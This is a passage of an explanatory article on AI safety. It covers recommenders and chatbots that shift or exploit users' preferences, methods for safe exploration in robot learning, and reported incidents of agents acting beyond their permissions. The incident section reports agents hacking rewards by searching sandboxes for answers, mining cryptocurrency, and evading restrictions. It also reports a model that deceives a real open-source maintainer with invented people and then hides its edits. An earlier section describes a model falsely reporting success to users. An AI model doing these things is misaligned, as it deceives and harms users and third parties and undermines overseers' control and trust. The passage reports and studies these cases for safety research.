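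A learner that optimizes each session separately compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows varied items. A learner that adds up all ten sessions shows the provocative ones instead. If later sessions count for less, it still does so at any discount factor above about 0.64 per session. The system can learn this from nothing more than data in which those first two sessions lead to more clicks later, even if nobody programs it to manipulate people and it has no explicit representation of taste.

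The same arithmetic would apply to a service that introduced someone to jazz. We can't tell a taste the person is glad to have acquired from one they would have rejected in advance by looking at clicks alone.

Many recommenders in use don't optimize this far ahead. YouTube's policy counted only rewards from the next few hours, so it would get no reward for changing a user's taste if the benefit came the following week. But other factors besides the reward used in training also determine the horizon.

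Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem with a small game. At each step, an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore future rewards and defect. With a basic learning algorithm, it almost always did.

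They then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the surviving agents cooperated, giving up reward now for more later. Population-based training had selected agents that did well over time, although each agent's own training didn't count future reward. Even without population-based training, a standard Q-learning algorithm cooperated most of the time in three of five runs, because its current action tended to match its previous one and its estimates mixed up the effects of the two.

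Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers.

A company can create a similar outer process without noticing. If engineers train several versions on immediate clicks and release the one with the best monthly retention, they select for long-run effects on users. OpenAI made this kind of selection for its April update. Engineers made many candidates and chose the one that A/B testers preferred and returned to most.

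### Recommenders that change simulated people

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which a Q-learning algorithm made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users more loyal to their own, based on a field study in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

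The algorithm learned a strategy with three phases. It first identified which way the user leaned, then showed mostly articles from the other side, though these earned few clicks. In the second half, it collected clicks from the user, who had by then become more partisan. It mirrored the strategy for left-wing and right-wing users but didn't use it on the centrist, because no article it showed could polarize that user.

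Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simple rule that picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one. The rule earned about as much, but the algorithm still learned the polarizing strategy every time they retrained it. A small advantage may therefore be enough to make a system manipulate its users.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a possible remedy along with the problem. Their simulated users chose more consistently when they had certain tastes, which made those tastes profitable for a recommender. The team scored each recommendation in three ways: by the user's taste at the time, by the user's starting taste, and by the taste that the user would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained some recommenders on the first score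 alone and others, the "penalized" ones, on the sum of all three:

| Recommender | Taste at the time | Starting taste | Taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items it showed had no value to its users when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, though much less.

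Both teams built the possibility of manipulation into their simulations, and Carroll and colleagues say so. The experiments therefore show that standard algorithms will exploit a way of changing people if one exists, but they can't show how easily a real feed changes its users.

People may also react to what a recommender does. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who starts at $x_0$, sees only articles at $u_0$ and always clicks ends up at

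$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)\,u_0$$

where $\eta$ measures how firmly the user holds on to the original opinion. With $\eta = 0.7$, a user who starts at −1 and sees only articles at +1 settles at −0.4. In the same model, a user who gradually cuts down on the service drifts back to −1.

### Language models and simulated ratings

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a feed does, because it writes its own content and can tailor it to one person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by repeatedly training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

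- When users said they wanted to do something self-destructive, it learned to encourage them.
- When a flight booking failed, it learned to report success, because users couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with them however extreme their views.

In the first setting, the team also tried a more realistic population in which only 2% of users rewarded the harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, and gave the harmful advice only to them and suitable advice to everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all, and with only 2% of such users they did not change. A company that looked at average scores would probably miss the problem.

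The harm did not require long-term planning, since these conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, the harm did not clearly increase. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective. Still, a short horizon does not prevent harm when an agent can easily get a high immediate rating by bad means.

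Using simulated users is a serious limitation, since nobody knows what share of real people would reward such replies. The GPT-4o episode makes it at least plausible that some would. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because it would be unethical to deploy a model that might learn to encourage drug use.

### What happens to real people

Studies of real users have found that they often approve of replies that may be bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On the rating scale, those who got a sycophantic version became about 1.06 points more convinced that they were right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiment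 measured intentions, not what people later did.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using automated tools that hid the raw text. They looked for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs or hand over personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This comparison doesn't establish that the assistant's behavior caused the higher ratings, because such conversations are often about relationships and other personal matters, which people may rate more warmly whatever the assistant does.

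Some users regretted the outcome. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and often came back upset, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret. In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed. Most still held them at the end, so even a later rating might have been positive.

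OpenAI and MIT studied well-being more directly by following 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could have caused this, or people who were already unhappy could have used the chatbot more.

The best evidence on recommenders comes from field experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds, and the results are mixed. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the services, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

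In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, however, Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues, although their party allegiance did not measurably change. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new political accounts, and they kept following those accounts after leaving it. This may help explain the result at Meta, where participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment removed them.

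Smaller changes to a feed can also affect users' attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down in X users' feeds for ten days during the 2024 US campaign, which changed the users' feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Those who left became slightly happier and less polarized on policy, but knew less about the news. That experiment removed the whole service, including messages from friends, so it is weak evidence about the recommender in particular.

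None of these experiments compared reinforcement learning with another way of ranking posts. They show that feeds can change some opinions, usually by a modest amount, but not that any system learned to change opinions because doing so increased its reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the published tests of YouTube's reinforcement learning recommender measured which videos people saw and how long they watched, not whether their preferences changed.

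### Remedies and their price

The simplest proposal is to shorten the horizon, so that a system gets no reward for changing people. This gives up the gains from optimizing over many visits. It also doesn't address flattery, and experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that an outer selection process can restore the incentive to change people. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to profit from its own influence. That worked in the small games but not in their news simulation.

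Carroll and colleagues' penalty keeps the long horizon. In the ten-session example, suppose the person's taste would have stayed the same without the recommender. Judged by that original taste, the provocative items earn 0.3 in every session, or 3.0 in total. The provocative plan then scores $7.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 13.0$ and the varied one scores $5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0$, so the long-horizon learner now selects the varied plan. In the team's simulation, the penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the team calls slight but few companies would. The method also needs a model that predicts how users' tastes would change, and it discourages some welcome changes along with the bad ones.

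*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system can change a user's preferences, instead of penalizing the change. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy, then caps both the change at each step and the total change over a period. The limit would allow small shifts that the penalty would count against the system. Somebody still has to choose the reference policy and decide how much influence is too much, and the paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

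Rewarding an agent for predicted clicks instead of real ones removes the incentive to influence the user's preferences only if the model of the user is never updated. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that, without updates, someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

For chatbots, developers can combine user ratings with other rewards and give the ratings a low weight. At Meta, the moderate weight prevented the repeated goodbyes but also lost about two-thirds of the gain in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, though they had not yet tried this. Developers can also use paid raters. This costs more, but Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses.

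Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter did not catch. Adding ordinary safety data was less effective, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It improved the model's scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

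Developers can also wait for better feedback. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, so that users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. An agent's pleasant manner should influence these judgements less, but users will give them less often, so each improvement will take longer.

Stricter release tests also have a commercial cost. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside experts found it safer, but some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

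## How can an agent learn by trial and error without causing damage?

OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but an update can't undo a collision between a robot and a person. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to let an agent try uncertain actions without causing irreversible harm.

### Why learning needs mistakes

An agent that learns only from reward has no information about an action's dangers until it has tried that action or a similar one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) concludes that such an agent can't learn a task without causing at least one catastrophe.

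Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain that researchers often study only "ergodic" environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Resets make this true in a simulator, but a wheeled robot that falls down a staircase can't get back to the top on its own.

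Cohen and colleagues then dropped the assumption and considered agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment that a computer could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. The proof assumes that the agent can't earn nearly maximal reward forever. The result need not apply to real robots, because their engineers don't demand good performance in every conceivable world and give them some knowledge of the actual one.

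Standard guarantees also concern average performance, which is a poor measure when one accident ends everything. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a fatal accident on its first day, and the chance on day $t$ is $1/(t+99)$, so it falls as the robot learns. The chance of getting through $T$ days is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t+99}\right) = \frac{99}{T+99}$$

After 1,000 days, the daily risk is below 0.1%, but the robot has only a 9% chance of lasting that long. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore requires the total extra risk from learning over the agent's whole life to approach zero.

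To learn without causing damage, an agent needs information about danger that doesn't come from its own accidents. Engineers can provide it through a cost signal, a filter on actions or a person who steps in.

### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 each time a robot touches a shelf and 0 otherwise. The agent has to maximize its expected total reward $J_R$ while keeping its expected total cost $J_C$ within a limit $d$:

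$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a multiplier. Training maximizes $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, and after each batch of attempts it also updates the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays below.

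Suppose the warehouse robot can drive fast, making 10 deliveries an hour and hitting 4 shelves, or carefully, making 8 deliveries and hitting 1. The limit is 2 hits an hour, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. Fast driving scores $10 - 4\lambda$ and careful driving scores $8 - \lambda$, so fast driving scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.67. Each hour of fast driving raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, so the robot breaks the limit for four hours before it switches to careful driving. Careful driving lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1 an hour, and after two hours the robot speeds up again. From then on, it repeats one fast hour and two careful ones, averaging exactly 2 hits an hour but breaking the limit every third hour.

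Real algorithms change their policies more gradually, but they have the same problem. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found that the multiplier tends to oscillate and overshoot, which causes violations during training. The paper reduced these swings by making the penalty also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating any such method as a hard safety filter, because a policy can break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

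The method also depends on an accurate cost signal. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which a learned cost model fails to detect an unsafe action. The multiplier grows without bound, but the policy stays unsafe because nothing in its training favours the safe action.

### What an average hides

Suppose a collision that injures a person adds 100 penalty points, and the limit is an average of 1 point per shift. A robot that causes one such collision every hundred shifts meets the limit exactly. A lower limit makes these collisions rarer, but any limit above zero still allows some.

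Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst episodes get. They trained simulated robots to navigate around hazards with five standard algorithms and a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, which is the usual measure. The clearest example of a misleading average was constrained policy optimization, an algorithm whose cost on one task averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

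Stronger penalties didn't help in the most cluttered tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including some that penalized the worst episodes directly, and the robots stopped doing the task before the worst episodes became acceptable. Simulated running robots with a speed limit were easier to control, and several methods kept their worst episodes within the limit with little loss of performance. They suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. A running robot can slow down slightly and still run, but a robot in a cluttered room may have hazards all along its route.

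Designers can instead limit the probability of an accident:

$$P(\text{the robot stays safe for the whole episode}) \ge 1-\delta$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm for such limits. Their theorem guarantees that if the first policy is safe, violations stay small throughout training with high probability. But the algorithm must estimate the risk again before each update. To keep the sampling error within one percentage point, with a failure chance of 0.1% per update, their formula requires at least 166,000 attempts per estimate. That is practical only in simulation, where they trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone. The version they used also didn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an even stricter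 requirement that no finite number of trials can confirm, namely that total cost stays within the limit with probability 1.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The policy can explore freely because the shield blocks its most dangerous actions.

One way to build such a filter for continuous movement is a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Suppose a robot must stay 0.3 m away from a person. If $x$ is the distance between them in metres, then $h = x - 0.3$ is the remaining margin. The filter allows any action that satisfies

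$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

With $k$ equal to 1 per second, the robot's approach speed in m/s may not exceed the remaining margin in metres. At 1 m, the margin is 0.7 m, so the robot may approach at up to 0.7 m/s. At 0.4 m it may approach at only 0.1 m/s, and at 0.3 m it has to stop. If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s at 0.4 m, the filter reduces this to 0.1 m/s, the closest permitted speed. An output of 0.05 m/s goes through unchanged. Even if the robot starts at 1 m and always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the margin in metres shrinks as $0.7e^{-t}$. It is 3.5 cm after three seconds and never reaches zero.

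That guarantee holds only if the distance reading is right. Suppose the sensor reads 0.2 m too high. When the person is 0.4 m away, the filter receives a reading of 0.6 m and permits 0.3 m/s, three times the safe speed. The robot doesn't stop until the person is 0.1 m away. An engineer who knows the largest possible sensor error can add it to the required distance, raising it to 0.5 m in this case, but the robot will then often move more slowly than necessary.

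The model of the situation can be wrong too. The calculation assumes that the robot changes speed instantly and that the person stands still. If the person is 1 m away and walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the rule allows the gap to close at no more than 0.7 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s. If there is a wall behind the robot, no available action satisfies the rule.

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a related method that gives the agent only safe actions to choose from. In simulated air hockey, it kept safety violations small but did not eliminate them, because the controller acts at intervals and the physics continues in between. The method also guarantees safety only one step at a time when other things are moving, so a prey animal could dodge every predator at each step and still end up surrounded.

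Robots that rely on cameras are especially hard to protect in this way. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in open surroundings. In its simulated tests with obstacles close to the target, AEGIS, a barrier filter for vision-language-action models, raised the share of episodes without a collision from 64% to 82% but lowered task completion from 52% to 32%. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, though a filter that blocks a robot's usual route without offering another could well reduce task completion.

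### A person who steps in

A person may recognize danger even when nobody can write down what counts as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues tested this with Atari games, defining certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and permanently replace the person.

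The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Blocker had failed because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, random exploration led the agent to a way of dying in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker didn't recognize as dangerous, and the extra points reinforced it.

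The team also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them, but the agents never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. As it had fewer bad experiences, later training overwrote the lessons from earlier ones, and the trained agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. This is a strong reason to keep a filter in place for as long as an agent is learning.

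Human oversight takes a lot of time. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples:

$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

Once the agent had learned to be cautious, only about one frame in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples from a cautious agent would have taken 110 days.

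A Google team (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an automatic recovery controller instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, they trained a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot with two controllers. One practised the task, and the recovery controller took over whenever the robot came close to falling, for example when it tilted more than about 15 degrees. Each takeover reduced the learning controller's reward, so it also learned to need fewer takeovers.

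The robot learned an energy-saving walk in 45 minutes of real practice and a narrow "catwalk" in 29 minutes, without falling. The recovery controller's share of the energy-saving practice dropped from 20% to almost nothing. Balancing on two legs was harder. The learner had already practised it in simulation, but the recovery controller was still active 67.5% of the time after 28 minutes, and *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls.

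The success relied on a great deal of prior knowledge. In simulation, the system predicted the robot's movements before handing control back to the learner. The real robot lacked the computing power for this, so each rescue lasted a fixed one second. The team also adjusted the takeover conditions on the real robot beforehand and replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller, which worked better on hardware. A falling robot is a relatively easy case because its sensors detect the danger and engineers know how to steady it.

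Later systems, such as RECAP, also use human corrections as training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human supervisor with rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the recorded path, the software usually guides it back. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the software returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a plug in 50 of 50 attempts, while a method that started from 20 demonstrations but had no interventions succeeded in none. The comparison did not measure damage. The rules avoid obstacles only because the demonstrated path did, so they offer little protection if someone moves an obstacle onto that path.

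*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to intervene, with a person still available as a backup. In theory, a learning agent could also decide for itself when it needs a person. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also found conditions under which it can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's. One condition is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea with an agent that acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in others. In practice, the hard part is judging similarity, since an open doorway and a closed glass door can look almost identical to a camera.

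### SafeLoop and SafeDojo on real robots

Two projects from 2026 applied these ideas to vision-language-action models. In both, the reinforcement learning took place away from the physical robot.

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left the robot's main policy frozen and added a system that can move the robot away from danger. A neural network uses camera images and joint positions to predict how likely a collision or a dropped object is, and how soon it might happen. About once a second, a second policy chooses whether to continue, save the current arm position as a safe point, or return to an earlier one. Because the main policy picks its actions partly at random, it may act differently on the next try.

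The team trained this second policy with PPO in simulation. They then adjusted the danger predictor with labelled real images and ran the policy unchanged on a real robot. The robot attempted three tasks 25 times each: folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and task success stayed about the same.

The simulated tests suggest that the retreat itself matters. With one base policy, 20.8% of attempts involved a collision, a jam or uncontrolled movement. Choosing a new action without retreating reduced this to 16.6%, while the full system reduced it to 5.2%. But retreating can't undo damage that has already happened, such as a broken cup. The saved point may not be safe either, because the system uses its own risk estimate to choose it.

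*SafeDojo* trains a robot's policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show if the robot took a given action. One network scores progress in these imagined attempts, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle. The training is set up as a constrained Markov decision process, meaning that the policy should make as much progress as it can while keeping its average collision cost within a limit. A multiplier sets how heavily collisions are penalized, and it rises when the average cost is over the limit. With a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a batch with an average cost of 0.5 raises the multiplier by $0.05 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.015$. The examples of collisions all came from a simulator, and the real robots supplied only collision-free demonstrations.

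The team then tested the policies on five tasks with Franka robot arms, including putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks, with a box in the way. Each method had 10 attempts at each task, or 50 in total:

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without touching the box | Completed after touching the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Imitation with a barrier filter (AEGIS) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
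| Reward only (PPO) | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Reward and cost limit (SafeVLA) | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Video model, reward only (WoVR) | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Video model, reward and cost limit (SafeDojo) | 38 | 35 | 3 |

SafeDojo's safe success rate was 70%, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 16% for the barrier filter. Its lead over those two comes mostly from completing more tasks, since all three rarely touched the box in completed attempts. WoVR is a better comparison for safety because it also learned in a video model and completed a similar number of tasks. Two-thirds of WoVR's completed attempts involved contact, compared with 3 of 38 for SafeDojo.

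Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 50 attempts per method. But the samples are far too small to establish that serious accidents are rare. A robot with a 1% chance of a serious accident per attempt would still have about a 60% chance of completing 50 attempts without one, and about a 47% chance of completing 75. The tests also covered only a few tasks and arrangements of objects, so more attempts at the same tasks would not show how the robot would behave in a different kitchen. The SafeDojo team also urges caution because the number of trials was small.

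Both projects show that training in simulation can make later behaviour on hardware safer, but not that a robot can explore safely on hardware. The Google experiment tested safe exploration more directly, though only for 102 minutes of practice.

### Why online harm is harder to limit

A robot's designers can measure distance, force and tilt, while developers of online agents often have no comparable measure of harm. A program can count deleted files, but it can't easily detect whether a message humiliated someone. If developers train a model to predict such harm, the agent may find cases the model misses, as the Road Runner agent did.

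Even when the cost is a simple number, a limit on its expected value can hide frequent violations on individual requests, as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes. For example, a shopping agent limited to an average of \$10 per request could spend \$2 on each of nine requests and \$80 on the tenth and still be within its limit.

Filters work online where designers can list what is permitted. Pinterest's bidding agent can choose from only nine small adjustments, and a shopping site can reject any payment above a fixed amount. But a barrier function also relies on the robot approaching danger gradually, so that the filter has time to slow it down. An online agent can send a confidential file with a single click, so a filter has no equivalent way to slow it down.

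Some harms also come from many actions combined. Saunders and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which repeated offensive messages on Twitter in 2016, and Facebook's spread of false stories during that year's US election. They argue that people watching in real time could have prevented both. This is plausible for Tay, because its individual messages were plainly offensive, but less convincing for a news feed, where each recommendation may look harmless and the damage comes from millions of them.

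The number of decisions also makes human supervision difficult. The person who watched Pong took 0.8 seconds per decision. At that speed, checking LinkedIn's 100,000 notification requests per second would require 80,000 people working at all times. A computer-use agent is easier to supervise because it can pause before an important step and wait for an answer. Developers can also restore a database from a backup, much as SafeLoop returns a robot arm to an earlier position, but they can't make people forget a message they have read.

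## What have agents done beyond what they were allowed to do?

Since late 2025, developers and testers have reported agents that affected computers or people outside their tasks. Almost all of these cases come from training or testing. They involve three kinds of failure, sometimes in the same incident. The first is reward hacking, such as copying the answers to a test. The second is causing side effects, such as deceiving a stranger to finish a task. The third is misjudging permissions, such as attacking a company after wrongly concluding that it is part of an exercise.

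### Mining cryptocurrency during training

ROME is an open-source coding agent built on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers while ROME was practising in cloud sandboxes. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the alerts came back in several runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

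The agent had used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a channel that could have given an outside computer remote access to a server. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The team describes harm to itself, saying the mining took computing power away from training, raised costs, and created legal risks.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. An action is instrumental if it helps to reach another goal, as earning money would help an agent that had to buy something. It is unclear what goal the mining served, since the team says it did nothing for the tasks. Reinforcement learning could still have strengthened the habit by accident, if the agent mined during attempts that succeeded. Or the model may have learned the pattern in pretraining, from the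 many texts about hijacked servers that mine cryptocurrency. The matching times show that the agent did the mining, but not which explanation is right. A better test would be to run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same tasks and compare how often it mined.

The team responded by building tasks with hidden pitfalls, such as a code edit where changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. It then added examples of safe behaviour on these tasks to the training data.

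### Looking for the answers

The link to reward is much clearer at DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues report that agents in training and evaluation searched the sandbox platform's own files and logs for leftover answers, and tried to forge requests from the user. Others looked outside the sandbox for existing programs that already did what the task asked them to write. A check of the final output can't detect this, so the agent earns the reward and becomes more likely to look for answers next time.

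DeepSeek's engineers noticed these attempts while running the platform and restricted access to the files and communication channels involved. One agent then tried to get around the restrictions. This attempt at reward hacking had the side effect of corrupting the filesystem's records and forcing the filesystem to shut down.

Other damage came from ordinary mistakes. One agent searched every file on its machine, including special system files, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a security exercise, another ran attack commands on its own machine instead of the intended target, with the same result. A third started a command that prints text forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of it. Huang and colleagues distinguish these cases from the search for answers because the agents were not trying to get around anything. The reported harm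 stayed within DeepSeek's systems, but many sandboxes share a kernel, so one crash can end the work of other agents on the same machine.

### A real maintainer in a simulated exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise that required each to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and had the developers' misuse filters switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

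Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

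The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The institute's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour.

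The nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Therefore, 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer in order to solve the exercise, so the deception was a side effect of pursuing the goal. But it also called the people it targeted "personas", as if the institute had invented them. If it really believed they were part of the exercise, its main failure would be misjudging what it was allowed to do.

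Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the incident. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued from the edited summary while another program simulated the internet.

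With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the team asked it directly after about four statements, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.
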